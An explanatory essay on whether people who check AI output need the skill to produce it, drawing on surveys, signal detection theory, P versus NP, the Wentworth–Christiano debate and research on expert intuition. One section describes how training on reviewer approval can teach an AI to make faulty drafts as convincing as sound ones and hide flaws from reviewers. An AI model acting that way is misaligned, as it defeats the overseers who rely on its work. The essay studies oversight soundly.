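# Whether checking AI output requires the skill to produce that output

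## What does it mean to check work, and what might it require?

Checking a piece of work means deciding whether it is sound, such as whether a translation carries the meaning of the original, whether a program does what its users need, or whether a shadow on a head scan is a bleed. Editors, auditors, journal referees and senior programmers do this for a living, and most of them first spent years producing the same kind of work. But AI systems now write code, draft contracts, translate documents and propose diagnoses, and the person who accepts or rejects the result sometimes could not have produced it.

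Whether people can check the work AI does for them depends on how two skills relate. Production skill is the ability to do a task from scratch, unaided, to a professional standard. Checking skill is the ability to tell sound work from faulty work in that task, with no hint about where the fault lies. Most experts have both, which makes it hard to tell whether checking skill depends on production skill or just tends to accompany it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that people working with AI should move toward specification (stating what the work should do), verification and oversight. They see that shift in experiments but, so far, barely in labour-market field data.

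Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year before. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. They mostly delegated work they could verify. One said Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The same intuition lies behind the P versus NP problem in computer science, that a solution can be far easier to check than to find.

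The survey report calls this difficulty the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it heavily. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation in 1983, as one of her "ironies of automation". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", something a gifted junior might suggest and only someone with experience would recognise as dangerous.

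This is evidence of what practitioners believe. Respondents were not anonymous and were describing their employer's product. The strongest models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old. Nobody tested whether the engineers who worried about their skills had become worse at catching errors.

### Three claims about practice

The engineers have different worries, which reflect different assumptions about how much practice a checker needs. One occasionally does a task without Claude, even when Claude could do it perfectly well, to stay sharp. That habit makes sense if a checker must keep practising the task. A senior engineer who learned software engineering "the hard way" mostly uses AI where they already know what the answer should look like, and would be more worried if they were earlier in their career. This assumes that a checker must have practised once.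 One member of staff advised newcomers to get good at having AI write the code and to concentrate on higher-level concepts and patterns, which assumes that a checker needs knowledge of the field but no practice in writing code.

People confuse these claims because the typical expert meets all the requirements, but the claims have very different consequences. If checkers must practise now, every reviewer needs regular hands-on work. If they must have practised once, today's senior staff are qualified, and the problem begins with people who never learned to do the work without AI. If knowledge is enough, schools can teach checking directly.

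*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defends the claim about past practice using the example of a junior attorney, who learns how contracts fit together by drafting them, reading precedent, making mistakes and revising. It argues that without drafting, the junior loses the mental framework needed to evaluate an AI's draft at all. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) describes a similar position for university mathematics, that students cannot critique a proof they could not have constructed, or spot an error in a derivation whose correct form they never absorbed. Osano presents this as the pessimistic reading and does not treat it as proven. Osano advises "construct before you delegate", but leaves open whether that order is a hard constraint on learning or an artefact of how universities have taught mathematics.

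What would decide between the claims? Comparing experts with novices won't, since experts have more knowledge, more past practice and more current practice all at once. The useful comparisons involve people who have some of these and not others:

| Who is checking | Prediction if checkers must practise now | Prediction if checkers must have practised once | Prediction if knowledge is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
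| Someone who does the task now | checks well | checks well | checks well |
| Someone who used to do it and stopped | checks poorly | checks well | checks well |
| Someone who has studied the field but never produced | checks poorly | checks poorly | checks well |
| A layperson | checks poorly | checks poorly | checks poorly |

The second row tests whether checking requires current practice. If the same people got worse at checking after they stopped producing, that would support the requirement, while lapsed practitioners who check as well as active ones would count heavily against it. However, someone who left radiology ten years ago has also missed ten years of new scanners and new findings, so a poor result could reflect outdated knowledge rather than lost practice.

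The third row tests the need for past practice. The cleanest experiment would randomly assign learners either to produce work or to spend the same hours studying good and faulty examples, then give everyone the same flawed work to check. If the producers found more errors, that would favour the attorney argument. A tie would favour the view that checking requires knowledge rather than practice. Because both practice claims use the word "must", one well-documented group of non-producers who check as well as practitioners would refute them in that field, but not the weaker claim that practice helps. There is no reason to expect the same answer for contracts, scans and code.

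### Reading, judging results and confirming

The skill needed to check work depends partly on the kind of checking. Osano notes that some forms of oversight take little, bounded effort, while others require close to the competence needed to produce the work. A student who cannot integrate a function can still check a proposed answer by differentiating it and seeing whether the original function comes back. To check a long proof, however, the student has to follow the reasoning.

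Most people take review to mean following the reasoning, where the checker reads the contract, code or proof and looks for what is wrong or missing. An outcome check judges the work by what it does, through tests, results or a machine-checked proof. One of Anthropic's backend engineers used Claude to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built themselves, and the designers were impressed. The designers' reaction is a reasonable test of how an interface looks and behaves, but it would not reveal a security hole. Outcome checks can also cover many items at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report from the system designer who watches for drift in a model's behaviour across many tasks. The system designer's job requires knowledge that a good radiologist may not have.

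Confirming an error is a narrower task than detecting one. Detection means finding an error that nobody has pointed out, and confirmation means judging whether an alleged error is real. Someone confirming an error already knows where to look and what to look for, so their success is weak evidence that they would have found it unprompted. For example, a lawyer might miss a contradiction between clauses 3 and 14 when reading a contract, then readily see it once a colleague puts the two side by side.

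Much everyday checking consists of comparing an answer with another source, without this close reading. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of those who answered the question about checking, roughly 75% said they check AI output at least some of the time, for instance against other material online. People can be in the habit of checking without being good at it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of the university students surveyed endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student who looked up authoritative sources for data and citations said that "my judgment is not yet that strong". Both studies rely on self-reports, so they cannot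 show how many errors the checking caught.

### What a checker can lack besides skill

A skilled person can still be a bad checker. In Gaube and colleagues' account, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, how well the available interventions work, and organisational conditions such as time and resources. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as one barrier to thinking critically at work.

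Checking work can also require information, which is easier to overlook than skill. Engineers at Anthropic described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacks much of what they know about how their team's code works. An outside reviewer has the same problem, however good a programmer they are. Without a specification or equivalent background knowledge, a reviewer can see that a function rounds down but not know whether it should.

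Attention and independence both fail in automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Their skill did not stop the wrong answer from swaying their judgement. A checker is also less independent when the producer explains its own work, since, as Osano points out, a step-by-step explanation helps a learner when it is right but makes an error more persuasive when it is wrong.

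Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes, often because the implementation is poor or the human has too little control over the system. A failed check is therefore ambiguous evidence about skill. If reviewers in a study miss most of the planted errors, this shows a lack of production skill only if they also had enough time, the relevant context and a chance to form their own view.

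### Measuring a checker

Measuring how well someone checks work requires both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the checker flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects every document would have a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

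d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z gives the point on the standard normal (bell) curve that has a given proportion of the curve below it. For a checker who flags 50% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones, z(0.50) = 0 because half the curve lies below 0, and z(0.05) = −1.645 because 5% lies below −1.645. The checker's d′ is therefore 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

The formula assumes that every item gives the checker some impression of wrongness. Faulty items tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the checker cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The checker also needs a threshold, a level of suspicion at which to flag an item, and this can change without changing d′. If the checker in the example lowers the threshold enough to flag 95% of faulty items and 50%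 of sound ones, the hit rate nearly doubles, but d′ is still 1.645, so the checker's skill has not improved.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal to whoever investigates the flags. Suppose 2,000 items arrive and 100 are faulty. At the strict threshold, the checker flags 50 faulty items and 95 sound ones, so about a third of the flags are real. At the suspicious threshold, it flags 95 faulty items and 950 sound ones, so about one flag in eleven is real. The better threshold depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a wasted investigation, and d′ doesn't measure that.

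Perfect scores must be adjusted before calculating d′, because z of 100% is infinite. One common correction adds half an item to the number of flags and one to the total number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Suppose two reviewers each check 20 faulty and 20 sound documents, and both flag every faulty one. The corrected d′ is about 3.4 for a reviewer who also flags one sound document and zero for a reviewer who flags all 20.

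Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory helps separate two ways an AI's advice can do damage. The advice can make sound and faulty work harder to tell apart, which lowers d′, or it can shift a person's threshold, which is how much evidence they want before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when an AI opens with a recommendation, judging the recommendation gets mixed up with judging the task, and the analyst's threshold shifts. A more skilled checker might remedy a lower d′, but a shifted threshold may call for a different procedure instead, such as having the checker commit to a view before seeing the AI's.

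The measure suits work that divides neatly into items, such as a set of scans. It is harder to apply to a 40-page contract, because there is no obvious count of the sound things a reviewer could have wrongly flagged. A study of contract review may therefore report hits but little about false alarms. A reviewer can also score a hit by rejecting a faulty contract for the wrong reason.

### Two ancient answers

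In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a general knowledge of knowledge, with no particular subject, would let someone tell a real doctor from an impostor. He thinks it would not, because testing a doctor means looking at cases of health and disease and asking whether what the doctor says is true and what the doctor does is right, which nobody can do without the medical art. A judge can therefore identify only a "fellow-artist". Socrates requires the judge to possess the art but doesn't address whether the judge must still be treating patients. He also assumes that the test examines the doctor's words and actions, not whether the patients get better.

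In *Politics*, Aristotle considers the same principle as an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account. The objection is that if only a physician can judge a physician, only political experts should judge officials. One of his replies is that "physician" covers the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class and the intelligent person who has studied the art, and that people credit the last with as much power to judge as the professors. This is an early form of the claim that knowledge is enough. Another reply is that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few experts. His best-known reply is that people without the art can recognise the products of some arts. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

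The householder is making an outcome check, and nobody is better placed to find some faults. Someone living in a house soon notices that the roof leaks or the kitchen is too small, but may live there for years without any sign that the beams are too thin.

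## When is checking easier than producing?

A roof takes weeks to build, but one night of heavy rain will show whether it leaks. Many people think this is typical and expect that someone who could never do a job can still check it with little effort. The generator–verifier gap is the difference in effort between producing a solution and checking one. Computer science has the most exact account of when that gap is wide.

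### Answers that are quick to check

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a computer can answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. It is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit, however long the evidence took to find. These limits matter because faster growth can make a method impractical. For a problem of size 100, a method whose steps grow as the square takes 10,000 steps, while one whose steps double with every unit of size takes about 10³⁰.

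In Sudoku, the question is whether the grid has a solution, and the certificate is a filled grid. The checker confirms that the clues are still in place and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes holds the digits 1 to 9. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 empty squares, which can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways. Good methods rule out nearly all of those without trying them, so a computer solves a newspaper puzzle in an instant. But nobody knows a method that stays fast as the grids get larger.

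Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that solutions to some problems can be checked quickly but not found quickly, though nobody has proved it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI researcher Jan Leike extends the idea well beyond computing. He says it is much easier to see who is playing a sport well than to play it well, and that people buying a smartphone can similarly judge one more easily than they could make one.

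Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do and tasks that are not. Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require searching hundreds of sites to answer but take much less work to confirm. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

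But Instagram, like the interface Claude built for the Anthropic engineer, is easy to check for some faults and very hard to check for others, such as careless storage of passwords.

Wei is mainly interested in how companies train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and a score for each one steers what it learns. His "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

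1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes seconds.
3. It is possible to verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The verdicts rank solutions from better to worse.

A law firm checking one contract doesn't need all of these conditions, such as the ability to check ten thousand contracts at once. But it does need agreement on what makes a contract good and a verdict that reflects the contract's quality, and both are hard to get. Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular.

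Preparation can make checking easier relative to producing. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with enough test cases a programmer can check code without reading it. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but an obscure name would still take some research. Whoever writes the key or the tests also needs to know the subject.

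### Claims that something does not exist

The diet is hard to check because the evidence takes years to arrive. Other claims are hard to check because of their logical form, as a small example from arithmetic shows.

Suppose someone wants to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller numbers. They can divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The 23rd prime, 83, divides 8,051 exactly and gives 97. Finding the answer this way takes 23 divisions, but checking it takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051.

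Now suppose the claim is that 8,053 is prime, so that nothing divides it except 1 and itself. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7. The producer therefore divides 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89 and gets a remainder every time. A checker who receives only the claim has to do the same 24 divisions. A checker who stopped after the first 22 primes would also mistake 8,051 for a prime, since it leaves a remainder for each of them.

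A single example is enough to show that a factor exists, but to show that none exists, both the producer and the checker have to rule out every candidate. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook asks of such negative claims, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?"

Cook describes certificates of primality, which prove that a number is prime and can take a great deal of computing to produce but very little to check. For 8,053, one kind (a Pratt certificate) consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker confirms that 2 to the power 8,052 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8,053, then divides 8,052 by each of its prime factors, which gives 4,026, 2,684, 732 and 132, and confirms that 2 to each of those powers leaves a remainder other than 1. By a theorem of number theory, only a prime can pass. For a number this small, the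 check is more work than dividing by each of the 24 primes below its square root. For a prime with several hundred digits, dividing by every candidate is infeasible, but a computer can check the certificate quickly. Some optimisation problems also have certificates, which show that no better solution exists or that no solution exists at all.

The claim "this code has no security hole" has the same form as "8,053 has no factors". The reviewer has to rule out every input that could break the program, while an attacker needs to find only one. A function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A machine-checked proof can serve as the certificate, but most code doesn't come with one. Similarly, a lawyer who approves a contract as free of loopholes has to rule out every possible loophole.

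This is also why confirming an error is much easier than finding one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Given Heawood's map, anyone who could follow the method could see it fail, just as anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is not prime when given the factors 83 and 97.

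### Is checking easier in general?

The comparison with NP shows less about ordinary work than it seems to. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP by definition contains only problems with answers that are easy to check. His counterexample to the idea that checking is always easier is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anybody can write one, such as a program that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

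Redoing a task is a reliable way to check it only when there is one right answer. Someone checking a long sum can add the numbers again and compare, so checking never takes much more work than producing. Contracts, designs and programs have many acceptable versions, so redoing them is less useful. For example, someone who writes a program that halts learns nothing about whether another person's program halts. Checking can then be harder than producing, because the producer can choose a version they understand, while the checker has to assess whatever the producer chose.

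Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a checker can refuse the hard cases. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is barely over six inches takes very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who receives a program that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction can send it back and ask for one that is easier to check.

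That reply suits AI especially well because another draft is so easy to generate. Leike made a related point in the discussion of his essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which proposes building AI that helps with alignment research. He argued that rejecting good proposals does less harm than accepting bad ones because more computing can replace the good ones. In signal-detection terms, the checker flags anything doubtful and tolerates the false alarms. Even so, Leike doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal.

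Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or water bottle, and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He says he missed these faults because "I don't know what to pay attention to". In the discussion, he describes a desk, chair and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without noticing, and when his neck hurts later, it takes him some thought to work out why. He expects such faults to be common because buyers who can't see a fault don't reward companies for removing it.

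Wentworth makes a similar point about outsourced software. A contractor sends back a lot of C code, and the client wants to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools could in principle check both. In practice, he says, specifying in the tool's language what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code, and the client may not know precisely what they want.

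One reader who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had changed the claim. The reader argued that to show checking is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to show that a buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than notice the flaws in this one. Christiano had drawn the same distinction in 2022, between "recognition is not trivial" and "recognition is as hard as generation". The reader is right about the relative effort, which is a good reason to buy refrigerators instead of building them. But this helps less when someone needs to know whether a particular refrigerator is any good, because a check can take a hundredth of the effort of production and still be beyond the person who has to do it.

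Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how many problems a check has to catch. Christiano said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching the problems.

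Wentworth sets a stricter standard because he has in mind alignment research that has to prevent an AI from killing people. He argues that one property that is both vital and hard to check is enough to rule out outsourcing such work, however easy the others are to check. A decent chance of catching mistakes is enough for meeting minutes but not for pacemaker software, so his argument also applies to some ordinary products.

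### When the producer is trying to pass the check

In the halting-program discussion, Wentworth suggested that checking tends to become harder than producing when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. An honest programmer isn't trying to hide mistakes, so some are easy to spot. Someone who plants a flaw can put all their effort into hiding it in one place, while the reviewer has to spread their effort over the whole program.

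Training an AI on reviewers' approval rewards anything that wins approval, including mistakes the reviewers miss, so the AI can mislead them without intending to. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of an AI's drafts are faulty, and a strict checker approves half of the sound drafts and 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the checker approves 400 sound and 10 faulty, so about 2.4% of the approved work is faulty. Asking for a new draft after every rejection doesn't change that share. If training then makes the faulty drafts as convincing as the sound ones, the checker approves 100 faulty drafts along with the 400 sound ones, and 20% of the approved work is faulty, the same share as with no checking.

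Wentworth argues more abstractly that this is the likely outcome. Of all the possible ten-page research proposals that would look good to a reviewer, he expects only an exponentially small share to be good as well, because being good is a further, demanding condition. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals by human authors, and that it does not account for the reviewer's skill. Wentworth answered that human authors can draw on their own thinking as they write, and so can trust the process as well as the result.

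Christiano accepts that in a short review, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. He thinks that in a long review, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, good work soon becomes the easier way to pass, though this depends on the kind of work. He did not measure this, and the answer probably varies by field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and treats more conceptual research as a harder case.

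Christiano's other reply is that AI critics could find problems for people to confirm. He says it may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but it is usually easy to check a correct claim that it has one. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, where entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another participant asked how this would ever establish that no problems were left. A reviewer can check each fault a critic reports, just as anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that 8,051 is not prime. When the critic stops reporting faults, the reviewer has only an unsupported claim that none remain, like the claim that 8,053 is prime.

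### Cost and competence

Checking takes competence, meaning the knowledge and skill to carry out the check, as well as effort, and a check can require a lot of one but little of the other. Without a certificate, checking that 8,053 is prime takes as much work as establishing it, but requires only school arithmetic. The security engineer at Anthropic who recognised that a proposal from Claude was dangerous may have needed only a moment, but thought that recognising the danger took experience.

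Someone who has never solved a Sudoku can check a finished grid, because the rules specify every condition a solution must meet. Checking therefore does not always require the skill to produce. Checking a long sum does require the ability to add, but so many people can add that it is easy to find a checker.

Judging a design is different because it means comparing the design with the alternatives. A couple looking at a kitchen plan can see whether the fridge door will open, but they need to know about other layouts to see that one of them would have avoided knocking down a wall. Calling a plan the best is another claim that something doesn't exist, in this case a better plan.

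| What the checker has to judge | Cost of checking compared with producing | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku | Far lower | The rules |
| That 83 × 97 = 8,051 | One multiplication against 23 divisions | How to multiply |
| That 8,053 is prime, with no certificate | The same 24 divisions | How to divide, and why 89 is far enough |
| The sum of two 900-digit numbers | About the same | How to add |
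| The facts in an essay | Sometimes higher | How to find and weigh sources |
| That a new diet is healthy | Years against seconds | How to run a trial and read the results |
| That a kitchen plan is a good one | Usually lower | The alternatives, and how kitchens go wrong |
| That a program has no security hole | Sometimes higher | How attackers break programs |

The middle column shows how much work a single check takes, but not how much work it takes to learn to check. In the discussion of Leike's essay, Christiano saw basically no question that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than generating one. Another participant pointed out that people first had to discover which attacks a good cryptosystem must withstand, and guessed that this took perhaps ten times as long as designing AES, an encryption standard used around the world. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. A cryptographer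 who has learned the known attacks can test a new cipher against them, perhaps in much less time than it takes to design one, but someone who hasn't learned them doesn't know what to test.

A lack of competence also undermines Christiano's advice to send back anything unclear, because the checker may not notice that something is unclear. One participant in the refrigerator discussion distinguished outputs a reviewer is unsure about, and can ask to have explained, from outputs the reviewer confidently misjudges. The participant thought a good reviewer would rarely make such misjudgements. The couple with the kitchen plan are not good reviewers of kitchens, and if the plan looks fine to them, they have no reason to ask for another.

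## How do experts come to sense that something is wrong?

The kitchen plan didn't bother the couple, but an expert often senses a problem before being able to say what it is.

One example is a neonatal intensive care nurse who was supervising a trainee when she walked past a baby and noticed that its colour was off and its skin mottled. She looked at the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and saw that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had seen the baby's temperature drop over four readings and had turned up the incubator's heat.

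In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) argue that the trainee could probably tell mottled skin from normal skin but lacked the pattern that connected the skin, the temperature and the bleeding. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents, most of them recalled in interviews by nurses, firefighters, naval officers and others. People misremember, so the researchers treat these accounts as a source of hypotheses.

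### Patterns in memory

The classic evidence for such patterns comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, psychologists Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each of several positions from real games, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When they arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

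The master therefore didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five things in mind at once, but that for a master one of those things can be a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces. They tested only one player at each level, but their results agreed with earlier experiments by Adriaan de Groot. The claim that masters have no advantage on random boards was too strong, because experts do remember random material from their own field better than novices do, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*.

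In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) both accept Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works. On Simon's view, a nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way as anyone recognises that a friend looks tired. The paper cites an estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

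People who recognize fewer patterns than an expert can still follow the expert's insight, just as they can confirm errors they wouldn't have detected. Kahneman and Klein say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but that weaker players could see these ideas were sound when someone led them through them.

### From recognition to doubt

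Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how people use these patterns. He developed it by studying firefighting commanders, who made most of their decisions in less than a minute. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, he and his colleagues found evidence of commanders comparing two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, commanders recognised the type of situation and knew the usual response.

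Recognising a situation also creates expectations, which are what a checker needs most. A lawyer who sees within a page that a draft is a commercial lease will expect certain clauses, including one on who pays for repairs. If that clause is missing, the draft may feel odd before the lawyer has worked out why. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, says that when evidence doesn't fit, people try to build a new account of the situation that explains it, which is slower and more deliberate than forming the first impression. Before acting, they also imagine carrying out the plan, much as a programmer might work through what a function would do with an empty list.

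Expectations let people notice things that haven't happened. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US Navy cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired a missile in his general direction. He prepared the crew to defend the ship, but he would have expected other ships in the area to report the missile too, and he noticed that none were. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was.

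According to an older theory, people notice a problem when enough small discrepancies have accumulated. Klein and colleagues object that it takes expertise to see something as a discrepancy. The trainee thought the falling temperature only meant that the baby was cold. However, Klein and colleagues mostly chose incidents with subtle signs, so the older theory may still describe problems that build up with obvious signs.

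Experts can also explain a discrepancy away. Another neonatal nurse was caring for a large baby who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar, but a quick test gave a safe reading, above the danger level of 45. She distrusted the test, repeated it several times and finally had a laboratory measure the level, which was 25. She was right to reject the evidence, but dismissing evidence that doesn't fit can also mislead. When Klein examined 25 poor decisions, the most common cause was lack of experience, but in some cases the decision-maker had all the information and explained away each clue. A reviewer who believes that an AI writes good code might dismiss a strange line in the same way.

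### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which some signs reliably accompany whatever the expert is judging. A burning building, for example, probably shows signs before it collapses, but public information is unlikely to predict a share price, because the price would already reflect it. The second condition is prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

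A review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Grain inspectors judge what others have produced, which suggests that people can develop expert judgement in a job that involves no production. But this list of occupations doesn't show how many of the inspectors had farmed.

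Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them. Confidence doesn't reliably show whether an intuition is right, because a bad intuition can feel the same as a good one. An auditor who is very good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud and may not know it.

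Checking AI output often meets the first condition. A program with a given fault usually fails in repeatable ways, and a broken hip looks the same on an X-ray whether a person or an AI wrote the report. However, the signs of an AI mistake may be less stable, because a company can replace the model at any time and the new one may make different mistakes.

Poor feedback is the bigger problem. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, but may not find out for years that it has a security hole. A lawyer may never learn that a clause was faulty if no dispute arises. Checkers usually hear about the errors they flag, because somebody looks into them, but they hear nothing about the errors they miss until one does damage. A reviewer could therefore become much more confident after a decade of approving AI drafts without becoming much better at finding errors.

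### What radiologists see at a glance

The best measurements of experts' first impressions come from radiology. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for a deliberate search. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. At that d′, a radiologist who notices 70% of abnormalities would also flag roughly 32% of normal images.

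Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect in mammograms. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that radiologists' d′ was about 0.7 when they saw an image for 250 milliseconds and about 1 when they saw it for two seconds, while novices could only guess. In another task, radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second and then marked the abnormality on a blank outline. They could tell that something was wrong, but their marks were no more accurate than chance.

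Researchers disagree about whether experts can ever tell from a glance where a problem is. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, nodules in chest X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds drew the attention of radiologists, but not of people without medical training, to the right place. If experts sometimes sense a problem without knowing where it is, they still have to search for it, as the nurse did when she went to the chart.

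An expert's first impression can pick up things that ordinary reading misses. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists looked briefly at mammograms that had passed as normal, from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. The radiologists could sense the cancer before overt signs appeared. But *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* found that individual impressions are unreliable. Thirty-nine radiologists judged the same images twice, for half a second each time. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor. A first impression is a reason to look harder, but it would be a bad basis for approving a scan.

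In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people did no better than chance even when they could look for as long as they liked. Radiologists don't produce the abnormalities they detect, so their sense that something is wrong can't come from doing so. In radiology, production skill means reaching a diagnosis unaided, so practising it largely consists of judging cases. Radiologists see tens of thousands of images over their careers, and they also study anatomy and disease. To separate the effects of seeing images from those of study, researchers have to train people who have done neither.

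### Cases and feedback without the career

Psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues developed training called perceptual and adaptive learning modules. In a module on skin tissue, the learner sees an image and chooses between normal tissue and four kinds of disease. The program gives the correct answer and highlights any diseased area. It chooses the next image based on the learner's speed and accuracy, and drops a category once the learner has identified it correctly three times in a row within a time limit. First- and second-year medical students improved their accuracy by about 13% in roughly 15 minutes.

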